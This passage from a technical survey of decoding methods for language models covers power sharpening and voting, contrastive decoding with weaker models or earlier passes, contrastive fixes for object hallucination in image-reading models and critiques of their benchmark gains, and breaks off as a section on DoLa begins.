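The best power thus depends on the question. Xiao and colleagues tested five powers from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH-500 problems, sampling 16 answers per problem in each run. The usual power of 4 scored 17 points lower on average than the best power for each problem, though picking the best of five noisy scores exaggerates this difference. Their method adjusts the power for each question without using the correct answer. It raises the power if answers that agree with each other tend to be more probable, and lowers it if they tend to be less probable.

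On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the adaptive method scored 81.4% on MATH-500, compared with 74.8% for a fixed power of 4. But the adaptive method finishes with a majority vote over several answers, while the fixed-power method returns only one. Ji and colleagues' ordinary majority vote scored 78.9%, which is more than half of that improvement. On Qwen2.5-7B, the adaptive method beat the ordinary vote by a wider margin, 73.4% to 67.0%, so adjusting the power may help there.

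### Why sharpening can spoil a majority vote

In the table above, raising the power from 1 to 4 makes a single answer more likely to be correct, from 48.0% to 54.2%, but makes a majority vote less reliable. The correct result wins the vote easily at a power of 1, where it leads its closest rival by 36 points. Its lead falls to 8.5 points at a power of 4, so a vote over a few answers could go either way. The vote worked because many moderately probable solutions reached the same result, and sharpening takes probability away from them.

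Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this effect in practice in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. They sampled eight answers per problem from three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on tests of programming, competition mathematics and university physics. They compared an equal vote with one that weighted each answer by its probability cubed, which corresponds to a power of 4. (For programs, they used the similarity between responses instead of matching final answers.) The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine settings, including all six in mathematics and physics. In the worst case, a small Nvidia model's score on competition problems fell from 34.1% with the equal vote to 15.7% with the weighted one, below the 21.5% it scored with a single sample.

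In one setting they examined more closely, the average probability of a correct answer rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but its average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 13.2 points to −7.2. Pass@k can't detect this problem because it doesn't measure whether the wrong answers agree with each other.

The losses are probably this large partly because the experiment reweighted eight ordinary samples instead of drawing new ones from the power distribution. If one answer's log-probability is 2 higher than another's, cubing the ratio of their probabilities gives it about 400 times the weight. Long answers often differ by much more than that, so the weighted vote can amount to picking the most probable of the eight, which favours short answers. In another test, Yang and colleagues found that a weighted vote and repeated sampling gave the same result on 99.6% of questions. But the weighted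 answers in that test came from Power-SMC, which had already done much of the sharpening, and the model got 91% of the questions right.

Their remedy is to weight each answer by its rank among the eight, with no extra credit for those near the top. This removed the large losses, and scores then ranged from 1.0 point below to 1.5 points above those of an equal vote.

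## Subtracting a weaker model: contrastive decoding

Sharpening fails when a model's most probable answer is a common mistake, since the model's own probabilities can't reveal the error. Contrastive decoding compares the model with a weaker one. Both models receive the same text at every step, and the method favors tokens to which the strong model assigns a much higher probability than the weak one does. Mistakes that any language model makes easily tend to be probable under both, so subtracting the weak model's scores makes them less likely to be chosen.

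### The difference of two models, with a cutoff

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the method for news, stories and encyclopedia articles, where searching for the most probable text leads to repetition. They paired a large model with the smallest one from the same family, for example OPT-13B from Meta with OPT-125M, which is about a hundredth of its size. The score of a token $v$ is the difference of the two log-probabilities:

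$$\log p_{\text{strong}}(v) - \log p_{\text{weak}}(v)$$

In one example, the strong model gives high probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the text already contains, and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". Contrastive decoding still scores "1961" higher because the weak model gives it a much lower probability than it gives the two place names.

By itself, this difference can favor absurd tokens. At the same point in the text, the strong model gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of only 0.000000003, but the weak model's probability is about 40,000 times smaller, so "NetMessage" scores higher than "1961". The difference also undervalues obvious tokens. After "unic", both models give the rest of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is nearly zero.

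The plausibility constraint fixes both problems. It discards tokens whose probability under the strong model is below a cutoff, which Li and colleagues set at a tenth of that model's top probability. "NetMessage" is far below the cutoff. After "unic", the right token has a probability of 0.99, so no other token can reach the cutoff and the right one is chosen whatever its score. Without the constraint, the output was gibberish, and its score for similarity to human writing fell from 0.92 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

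With the constraint, human raters judged contrastive decoding's text more coherent than top-p sampling's 2.6 times as often as they judged it less coherent. Using the strong model as its own weak model produced repetitive text, and a simple table of three-word sequences was too crude a weak model to make the strong model's typical mistakes. The method also made summaries worse. Li and colleagues said this was because the small model's most probable summaries were good.

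### The version for reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the strength of the subtraction adjustable. For tokens that pass the cutoff, the new logit is

$$z = (1 + \beta)\, z_{\text{strong}} - \beta\, z_{\text{weak}}$$

In terms of probabilities, this is

$$p(v) \propto p_{\text{strong}}(v) \left(\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(v)}{p_{\text{weak}}(v)}\right)^{\beta}$$

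When $\beta$ is zero, the weak model has no effect. As $\beta$ grows, the ratio dominates and the ranking approaches that of Li and colleagues.

Suppose that three tokens are in the running, with a cutoff of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.5$:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Weak model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Ratio of the two | 0.83 | 4 | 30 |
| Strong probability × square root of the ratio | 0.46 | 0.80 | discarded |
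| Final probability | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |

The cutoff is 0.05 (a tenth of 0.50), so it removes C. Greedy decoding would pick A from the strong model alone, but it picks B after the subtraction. Without the cutoff, C would easily have the highest ratio. At $\beta = 0.5$, C would score 0.16 and lose even without the cutoff, and it would overtake B only if $\beta$ were above about 1.3. A moderate $\beta$ therefore gives some protection against absurd tokens even without a cutoff, which fits O'Brien and Lewis's finding that the exact cutoff matters little when $\beta$ is below 1.

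### Results on LLaMA

O'Brien and Lewis used the first generation of LLaMA, Meta's base models from 2023, with a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on the same data as the weak side. The prompts contained eight worked examples with chains of thought, which makes the baseline stronger than a bare question. These are the GSM8K scores with greedy decoding:

| Strong model | No subtraction | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
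|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.7% | 11.5% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.0% | 21.0% | 22.9% | 20.4% |
| LLaMA-30B | 35.2% | 40.0% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| LLaMA-65B | 51.0% | 57.7% | 56.8% | 44.6% |

The largest model gains 6.7 points at $\beta = 0.25$, reaching 57.7%, and loses 6.4 at $\beta = 1$. The 56.8% it scores at $\beta = 0.5$, the paper's usual setting, is the fairer number, because 57.7% is the best result from several settings tried on the same benchmark. The method adds only about 3% to the computation for each answer.

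These scores are outdated, since much smaller models now score far higher without subtraction. The results are still useful because O'Brien and Lewis tested where the method stops working.

With contrastive decoding, LLaMA-65B fell from 10.6% to 10.3% on MATH, a larger set of competition problems like those in MATH-500. The method also gave no consistent gain on GSM8K when the worked examples in the prompt gave only the answers. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that in both cases the task is too hard for the strong model, which leaves little difference between the two models to amplify. On tests of factual recall, the method lowered scores by about 2 points (from 72.2% to 69.9% on trivia questions). On bare arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, LLaMA-65B fell from 58.4% to 57.6%.

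They also read the answers to 100 GSM8K questions and sorted the errors by hand:

| Main error | Greedy decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 8 |
| Missing step | 22 | 20 |
| Misunderstood the problem | 24 | 21 |
| Excessive repetition | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 54 | 52 |

They conclude that the method is worse at arithmetic and better at logical reasoning. The table supports this only weakly, because every change is four questions or fewer, though the separate arithmetic test is consistent with it. A comparison of 26,000 sampled answers is more informative. With the subtraction, answers copied less from the question, but they were about as long and followed the expected format about as often. The gain therefore doesn't come from longer reasoning or better formatting, which explained some of the improvements from other methods.

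### Testing the constraint by itself

When answers are sampled, the plausibility constraint could explain the gains from contrastive decoding, since removing unlikely tokens helps by itself. O'Brien and Lewis tested this by sampling LLaMA-65B's answers with the constraint and $\beta$ set to zero. This improved single samples but did not improve a majority vote over many samples. The full method raised the accuracy of a vote over 20 samples from 68.0% to 74.0%.

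This rules out truncation as the explanation for the better vote, but not a temperature effect. If a weak model gave every token the same probability, the formula would just multiply the strong model's logits by $1 + \beta$, which at $\beta = 0.5$ is the same as a temperature of 0.67. Weak models don't have uniform distributions, but they usually have flatter ones than strong models, so the subtraction probably sharpens the distribution somewhat. A vote at several lower temperatures would have tested this.

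Truncation and sharpening can't explain the greedy results, because the most probable token always passes the cutoff and stays the most probable at any temperature. The rise from 51.0% to 56.8% must therefore come from the weak model changing which token ranks first.

It is less clear that the penalty has to come from a weak language model. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, compared many decoding algorithms on Llama 2, the next generation. One of them subtracts a score based only on which phrases the text already contains, so it discourages repetition and has no other knowledge. These are GSM8K scores:

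| | Greedy | Beam search | Repetition penalty | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.9% | 17.2% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 32.0% | 33.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 57.4% | 59.4% | 60.7% | 63.9% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 51.9% | 50.9% | 52.0% | 52.2% |

The repetition penalty gives 89% of contrastive decoding's gain on the smallest base model, 70% on the next and 51% on the largest. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discouraging the model from repeating text already in its context, which is consistent with the reduced copying in O'Brien and Lewis's samples. On the 70B model, the penalty leaves another 3 points of the gain unexplained, which may come from subtracting the weak model.

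The comparison also independently confirms the original gains, with two qualifications. First, Shi and colleagues tuned every method separately for each test. When they used one setting for all tests, contrastive decoding's average relative score on Llama-2-7B fell by 9.4%. Second, the gain almost disappeared on the chat version of the 70B model. Chat training makes a model's next-token distributions much more concentrated, so a decoding algorithm has fewer choices between similarly likely tokens to change.

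### What the weak model contributes

In the worked example, the strong model gives A a probability of 0.50 and B 0.40. If the weak model's probabilities for A and B were swapped, the same calculation would choose A instead of B. The strong model's distribution is the same in both cases. The weak model adds information about which tokens are generic, meaning that a model with little skill would also produce them.

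The 1.5B model can't be the source of the extra correct solutions, because LLaMA-7B gets only 10.7% on GSM8K by itself and the 1.5B model presumably gets less. The method also picks only tokens to which the strong model already gave fairly high probability. The gain therefore seems to come from an ability the strong model already had, which the weaker model helps bring out by showing which of those likely tokens to penalize.

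*RAST* worked in the opposite direction, adding a small model's training changes to a large one. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) also works this way, using a 1.5B reasoning model to guide Qwen2.5-32B, which is 21 times larger. It reports a relative improvement of 21.5% over six benchmarks. As with *RAST*, the result partly reflects skill that comes from the small model.

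A useful weak model has to be weak in the right way. When O'Brien and Lewis subtracted the fully trained LLaMA-7B from LLaMA-65B, the score dropped to 49.9%, slightly below greedy decoding. Subtracting the same 7B model from a tenth of the way through its training gave 57.0%. A fully trained 7B model has presumably learned too much of what makes the 65B model good, so the subtraction removes skill along with the mistakes. They also tried LLaMA-65B itself as the weak side, with incorrect worked examples in its prompt. That reached only 52.0%, perhaps because bad examples don't weaken the model very much. (It still solved 41.3% of problems with them.)

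Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer a theory of why a large gap helps. Suppose that a token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. The difference between the two models then shows the trend, and adding $\beta$ times that difference to the strong model's logit continues the line to a larger, imaginary model:

$$\text{imaginary size} = \text{strong size} \times \left(\frac{\text{strong size}}{\text{weak size}}\right)^{\beta}$$

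For LLaMA-65B and the 1.5B model, $\beta = 0.5$ gives 65 × √(65/1.5), or about 430 billion weights. With a 7B weak model, it gives only about 200 billion. The theory also explains why both models should come from the same family. If they were trained on different text, the subtraction would also exaggerate the differences between the texts.

The linear extrapolation fails if taken too far. At $\beta = 1$ it corresponds to a model with 2.8 trillion weights, yet LLaMA-65B scores lower than it does with greedy decoding. Chang and colleagues illustrate one cause with a question whose clues point to bees. Both models can work out that answer, but only the large one also gives "invertebrates" a substantial probability. The probability of "invertebrates" therefore rises steeply with model size, while that of "bees" is already high in the small model. The method extends both trends and ranks "invertebrates"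 first, even though many invertebrates can't fly. This "obvious blindness" would explain the losses on factual recall and simple arithmetic, where the weak model is often right. The plausibility constraint helps only when the worse token is improbable enough to discard.

Contrastive decoding should do best at steps where the weak model is likely to fail and the strong one is not. *LightReasoner* (2025) reports that strong disagreement between two such models often marks the critical steps of a solution, and uses those steps to train the strong model.

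### Contrasting two stages of one model

Recent versions often do without a second model. Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, worked with looped language models, which pass the text through the same block of layers several times before choosing a token. Huginn runs its loop 32 times and Ouro-1.4B runs its loop four times. LoopCD treats the output of the last pass as the strong model and that of an early pass, such as the eighth of 32, as the weak one. The computation has already happened, so generation slows by only 1 or 2%. (Subtracting an earlier layer of an ordinary model is a close relative.)

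Yu and colleagues also ran a control that earlier work lacked. They added random noise to the model's final internal state and subtracted the resulting distribution instead of the early one. If any damaged copy of the model were good enough, subtracting the noisy distribution should work equally well. These are the scores when LoopCD uses one setting per model for every benchmark. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several steps of commonsense reasoning.

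| | Huginn, greedy | Huginn, noise | Huginn, LoopCD | Ouro, greedy | Ouro, noise | Ouro, LoopCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.2% | 33.4% | 36.4% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 13.6% | 14.2% | 15.6% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| HumanEval | 24.4% | 23.8% | 30.5% | 69.5% | 72.0% | 71.3% |
| MBPP | 40.7% | 42.6% | 42.1% | 72.8% | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| StrategyQA | 54.0% | 53.1% | 55.2% | 64.0% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

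On Huginn, the early pass clearly beats noise on GSM8K and HumanEval, so it carries useful information. The gains held across four random starting states. On Ouro, LoopCD beats noise by more than a point only on GSM8K and MBPP. Yu and colleagues' main results look better (81.1% for Ouro on GSM8K and 74.4% on HumanEval), but they chose the best of six settings for each benchmark, or nine for Huginn. The noise control had one fixed setting, so part of LoopCD's lead over it in those results is due to tuning.

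At about a tenth of tokens, the lead of Huginn's final choice over the alternatives peaks in an early pass and then shrinks. Applying LoopCD only at these tokens gave 2.5 of the 3.2 points gained on GSM8K. In one problem, ten ducks need 35 pounds of insects a week, and the question is how much they need per day. Greedy decoding multiplied 35 by 7, whereas LoopCD correctly divided and got 5.

The subtraction can also break a correct solution. In another problem, the correct step was 43 × 3 = 129. Both passes favored "2" as the second digit, but the early pass was slightly more confident, so the subtraction penalized the right digit and promoted a comma, which led to "1,293". This is another case of obvious blindness, at a token above the cutoff. On GSM8K, LoopCD repaired about three answers for every two it broke.

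Other methods subtract only at uncertain tokens, so that the subtraction can't disturb the easy ones. *Less is More* (2025) produces the weaker prediction by adding a negative prompt. *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the tokens the model was confident about with a meaningless placeholder. It then subtracts the prediction based on this altered text from the normal one, using O'Brien and Lewis's formula. On four sets of competition problems, including AIME, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion weights by about 3 to 5% over ordinary sampling. This suggests that subtraction can still help modern reasoning models, although the weaker prediction now comes from the same model with less information.

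### Using the contrast to shorten reasoning

A contrast can also change how a model reasons without trying to make it more accurate. Reasoning models often reach the right answer and then check it repeatedly. Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, use the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B to cut this checking in Qwen3-32B. The small model reads the large model's reasoning twice at every step, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything. The method adds the difference to the large model's logits:

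$$z = z_{\text{large}} + 5\,(z_{\text{brief}} - z_{\text{verbose}})$$

The large model's probabilities still limit which tokens are available, and the small model cannot directly raise or lower the logit for ending the reasoning. Tokens that start another check, such as "But", lose probability once an answer has been written. At the sampling temperature of 0.6, a token that is half as probable under the brief instruction as under the verbose one becomes about 320 times less likely relative to a token that is equally probable under both.

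These are the results on 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming, with three runs per problem:

| | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be brief, given to the large model | −25% | −1.0 |
| Blocking words such as "wait" and "but" | −20% | −2.7 |
| DoubtLess | −31% | −0.9 |
| Same adjustments, given to random tokens | −1% | +0.8 |

The last row shows a well-designed control, in which adjustments of the same size are applied to tokens chosen at random from those available. The reasoning stays about as long as before, so the shortening depends on which tokens the small model favors. Luo and Chen describe accuracy as unchanged, though the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 1.0. On the six benchmarks where they could locate the answer in the reasoning, 65% to 89% of the removed tokens came after the correct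 answer first appeared.

The small model is useful here because it can detect whether a text is about to start another check, even if it couldn't solve the problem. With the more capable Qwen3-1.7B in its place at the same strength, reasoning on AIME 2025 shrank by 58% and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 50.0%. A weaker model isn't strictly necessary. When Qwen3-32B itself read the text under both instructions, with the strength reduced from 5 to 1, it used 26% fewer tokens and scored 73.3%.

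Asking Qwen3-32B to be brief did about as well on AIME 2025, using 28% fewer tokens than the unaltered model and scoring 3.3 points higher. The contrast has a clearer advantage on models that respond less to such an instruction. On two mathematics contests, the instruction shortened EXAONE-4.0-32B's reasoning by 8% and Granite-4.2-30B's by 14%, while DoubtLess, which contrasts each model with a small one from its family, shortened it by 25% and 40%.

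## Contrastive decoding against object errors in image-reading models

Models that answer questions about images sometimes name objects that aren't there, an error researchers call object hallucination. Shown a dog in a chair, a model may add a dining table and a fork because these often appear in scenes with chairs. A common explanation is that the model relies too much on which objects usually appear together and too little on the image. If so, one could make the image harder to read, see which answers become more probable, and reduce their scores accordingly. The weaker prediction used for contrast then comes from the same model with a worse input.

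### Three ways to spoil the input

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add random noise to the image and run the model on both the original and the noisy version at every step. They combine the two sets of logits using O'Brien and Lewis's formula with a strength of 1, and apply the plausibility constraint with a cutoff of 0.1. Their motivating example is a photograph of a black banana. As the noise increases, "black" becomes less probable and "yellow" and "green" more probable, so subtracting the noisy prediction should favor "black".

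Instruction Contrastive Decoding distorts the instruction rather than the image, for example by telling the model that it is "a confused objects detector". Self-Introspective Decoding discards most of the image after the network's early layers, keeping only the parts that receive the least attention.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). *RePOPE* (2025) describes the most common variant as having 500 COCO images with six questions each, where the correct answer to half the questions is "yes". There are three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version uses any absent object, the popular version uses common ones, and the adversarial version uses objects that often appear with those in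 the image. Other variants use images from the GQA and A-OKVQA collections.

On the random COCO questions, Leng and colleagues raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, from 83.3% to 87.7%. But the 83.3% comes from plain sampling, which is a poor way to answer a yes-or-no question. Greedy decoding alone scored 87.1%, which accounts for 3.8 of the 4.4 points. Adding the contrast to greedy decoding raised accuracy by 1.4 points.

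### More "yes" answers

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that even this smaller gain has nothing to do with hallucination. They counted how often LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" under greedy decoding, with and without the contrast:

| | COCO random, accuracy | COCO random, "yes" | GQA adversarial, accuracy | GQA adversarial, "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
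| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 87.9% | 42.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% |
| Noisy image by itself | 76.7% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |

The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions. On the COCO questions, the model answers "yes" too rarely, so pushing it towards "yes" corrects more answers than it makes wrong. On the GQA questions, it already answers "yes" too often, so the same push lowers accuracy.

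These numbers also reveal how often the model confirms an absent object. Let $t$ be the share of "yes" answers when the object is present and $f$ the share when it is absent. Since each case makes up half of the questions, the overall share of "yes" answers is $s = (t + f)/2$ and the accuracy is $a = (t + 1 - f)/2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$f = s - a + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Visual Contrastive Decoding raises $f$ from 2.1% to 7.8% on the COCO questions and from 23.1% to 35.3% on the GQA questions, so the model confirms absent objects more often, even where accuracy improves. Accuracy improves there because the model also confirms present objects more often, 85.0% of the time instead of 76.3%.

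The same calculation contradicts the idea that noise brings out hallucinations. With only the noisy image, the model confirms absent objects 1.5% of the time on COCO and 19.8% on GQA, less often than with the clean image. Noise hides objects, so the model answers "no", and subtracting a prediction that leans towards "no" pushes the final answer towards "yes". In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA wrongly counts four uncut fruits in a picture. With increasing noise it counts three, two and then none, and contrastive decoding still gives four. (The banana example may be different, because a question about color has no answer that simply means the object can't be seen.)

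### How the constraint makes sampling less random

Many of the reported gains are measured against plain sampling, which the plausibility constraint improves by itself. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Is there a cell phone in the image?" LLaVA assigns a probability of 91.2% to the correct answer, "no", and 8.8% to "yes", so plain sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. Leng and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.1, which keeps only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the top one. The threshold here is 9.12%, which "yes" just misses, so the model always answers "no", as it would under greedy decoding.

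When there are only two possible answers, this cutoff removes the less likely one if the other's probability is above 10/11 (about 91%). Otherwise, the answer is still sampled at random. Sampling with the cutoff is therefore closer to greedy decoding, but not equivalent to it. On the random GQA questions, the cutoff raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, while greedy decoding scores 89.4%.

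### Irrelevant substitutes

To test their explanation, Yin and colleagues replaced the contrast with changes that could not reduce hallucination. If an irrelevant change raises the score as much as the real method does, the score is no evidence that the real method works as intended. One substitute adds the request "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. Another changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. For sampling, the substitute is the plausibility constraint without the subtraction. These are LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on the COCO questions:

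| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy decoding** | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 87.9% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Request for "yes" | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| "Yes" forced in close cases | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% |
| **Plain sampling** | 83.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 87.8% | 85.8% | 81.1% |
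| Instruction Contrastive Decoding | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 86.6% | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Constraint alone | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

Forcing "yes" in close cases beats both real methods in all three versions, but it also lowers accuracy where they do. The model already answers "yes" too often on the adversarial A-OKVQA questions, and there forcing "yes" lowers accuracy from 78.8% to 75.0%, while Visual Contrastive Decoding lowers it to 75.5%.

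With sampling, Instruction Contrastive Decoding scores exactly the same as the constraint alone. Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gains, but this overstates its role in Visual Contrastive Decoding on COCO, where the full method scores 2.4 points higher than the constraint alone on the random questions. The push towards "yes" probably explains much of that lead, since the share of "yes" answers rises from 39.8% to 46.4%. On the popular and adversarial GQA questions, where the model's "yes" and "no" answers are closer to balanced at the start, the constraint accounts for all but 0.1 points of the method's gain.

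Two methods with equal scores may still have changed different answers. The contrast could be correcting some hallucinations while its push towards "yes" causes new errors on other questions. Ruling this out requires checking the answers to individual questions.

### Inside the layers

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026), Bendre, Gupta and colleagues measured how far contrastive decoding methods move LLaVA-1.5-7B's log-odds of "yes" on 9,000 COCO questions. A useful method would lower the log-odds when the model wrongly says an absent object is present. Visual Contrastive Decoding raised them for 96.5% of these 257 errors, by 3.3 on average, compared with 3.6 for correct "yes" answers.

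They also calculated how often a method pushes a correct "yes" more strongly towards "yes" than a wrong one. Visual Contrastive Decoding scored 52%, Instruction Contrastive Decoding 64% and Self-Introspective Decoding 69%, where chance is 50%. To check that the test could detect a useful correction, they built an artificial one from a simple classifier, trained on the network's hidden states to tell whether the object is present. This correction scored about 89%. The classifier worked well from the eighth of the network's 32 layers onwards, so the model has information about which objects are present, but the contrast barely uses it. The shift from the noisy image peaks later, at layer 19, and the remaining layers cancel about four-fifths of it.

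Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrast with a single number, added to the log-odds of "yes" for every question:

| | Accuracy on 9,000 COCO questions |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.5% |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 85.0% |
| Instruction Contrastive Decoding | 85.0% |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 85.9% |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding's average shift, added to every question | 86.5% |
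| Best single number | 86.9% |

This is a stricter test than Yin and colleagues' substitutes, because the average shift keeps the method's overall push and removes only the differences between questions. Accuracy improves without those differences, so they were harmful. The best number shows a small latent ability, since the model can recognize more objects than it confirms. But finding that number required the answer key, and it would be different for questions that the model answers "yes" too often.

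### Free descriptions

A push towards "yes" can't explain gains when a model describes an image in its own words. Yin and colleagues had already found that contrastive decoding made LLaVA's descriptions worse than greedy decoding did. Bendre and colleagues extended the test to two newer models and 500 images. The table gives the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object, so lower is better:

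| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding does best on every model. On the two newer models, the constraint alone beats both contrastive methods, even though those methods include the same constraint. The subtraction therefore seems to make these models' descriptions worse.

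Self-Introspective Decoding beats the constraint on LLaVA by 1.6 points. But when Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size, the error rate was 51.4% or 51.5%, about 2 points better than with the constraint alone. Random noise contains no information about the image, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

They also report that the contrast raises the logits of most absent objects that the models name. This is weaker evidence, because only differences between logits affect the choice of token. A better test is whether the contrast raises the logits of present objects more than those of absent ones. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, Self-Introspective Decoding did this on all three models (on LLaVA, the average change was +0.51 for present objects and −0.19 for absent ones). The other two methods showed no consistent difference.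 The contrast in Self-Introspective Decoding may therefore contain some useful information, though not enough to beat greedy decoding in descriptions.

### Attempts to rescue the contrast

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, come closest to a defense. They accept that POPE scores are misleading, and they test the subtraction without the constraint on multiple-choice questions, which have no "yes" to favor. The model has to pick the one visible object out of five. They also include AvisC, a method that keeps the parts of the image with the most attention and blanks out the rest before subtracting. These are the scores on 2,000 images:

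| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 71.1% | 87.2% | 47.2% | 21.8% |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 69.2% | 85.1% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Instruction Contrastive Decoding | 77.5% | 87.7% | 41.7% | 12.8% |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 81.5% | 93.0% | 50.1% | 31.6% |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 91.0% | 71.3% | 39.8% |

Visual Contrastive Decoding fails again, while Self-Introspective Decoding and AvisC help on all four models. But the baseline is plain sampling, and subtracting a nearly flat prediction at a strength of 1 is much like halving the temperature. Both successful methods may therefore help mainly by making sampling less random, especially since they keep opposite parts of the image. Comparing them with greedy decoding would settle this. AvisC's advantage also disappeared in free descriptions, where its hallucination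 score was slightly worse than plain sampling's (48.0 versus 46.4). Self-Introspective Decoding improved the score to 39.0.

The best evidence that some benefit remains is in *BTS* (2026), which uses greedy decoding as the baseline. On 2,400 adversarial POPE questions, subtracting the prediction from a noisy image corrected 49 of LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers but made 96 correct ones wrong. Another method, which subtracts a prediction made without the image and does so only on some questions, corrected 21 answers and made 6 wrong, raising accuracy from 83.8% to 84.4%. Wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers both became rarer, so a general shift toward "yes" or "no" can't explain the gain. On POPE's random questions, though, this method corrected 8 answers and made 7 wrong.

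Papers on other recent methods still report larger improvements. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports significant POPE gains from subtracting a prediction based on the image encoder's early layers. It also notes that the models tend to answer "no", and a push towards "yes" improves scores when models have that tendency. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) compares its method with greedy decoding as a control and reports improvements in both POPE answers and descriptions.

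Small gains on POPE are hard to compare across papers because the scores also depend on how the experimenters read the answers. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found a scoring rule that compares the logits of "yes" and "no" in lower case and without a leading space. LLaVA-1.5-7B never writes these tokens, because its answers start with a space and a capital letter. Reading the right tokens raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 76.1 to 82.2 on the adversarial questions. Five of the six papers they surveyed reported gains smaller than this 6.1-point difference. None of the six stated its scoring rule, so we don't know whether any of them made this mistake. With the correct rule, Jayakumar and Thilak tried nine corrections of their own, three of them contrastive, and none beat greedy decoding.

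## Subtracting an earlier layer of the same model: DoLa

Contrastive decoding needs neither a second model nor a damaged input, because a language model already computes weaker predictions before its final one. The network is a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA-7B). Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, a list of numbers, and after the last layer an output map turns the hidden state into a logit for every token. Applying the same map after an earlier layer, such as layer 16, gives a prediction as if the network ended there. This prediction can be sensible because the hidden state changes gradually from layer to layer.

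Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a decoding algorithm, *DoLa*, on such early predictions. They hypothesized that lower layers mostly handle grammar and general plausibility, while factual knowledge enters in later layers. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has about the same probability at every layer, but the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the upper layers. Subtracting an early prediction should therefore favor "Olympia".

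To test the hypothesis, the researchers looked for the layer of LLaMA-7B whose prediction differed most from the final one. For ordinary words, it was layer 0 (the word embedding, before any processing) 76% of the time. For names, it was layer 0 only 36% of the time, and layer 16 or higher 59% of the time. So predictions of names often keep changing until late in the network. This may not reflect factual recall, though, because names are also harder to predict than words like "the".

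### How DoLa chooses and subtracts a layer

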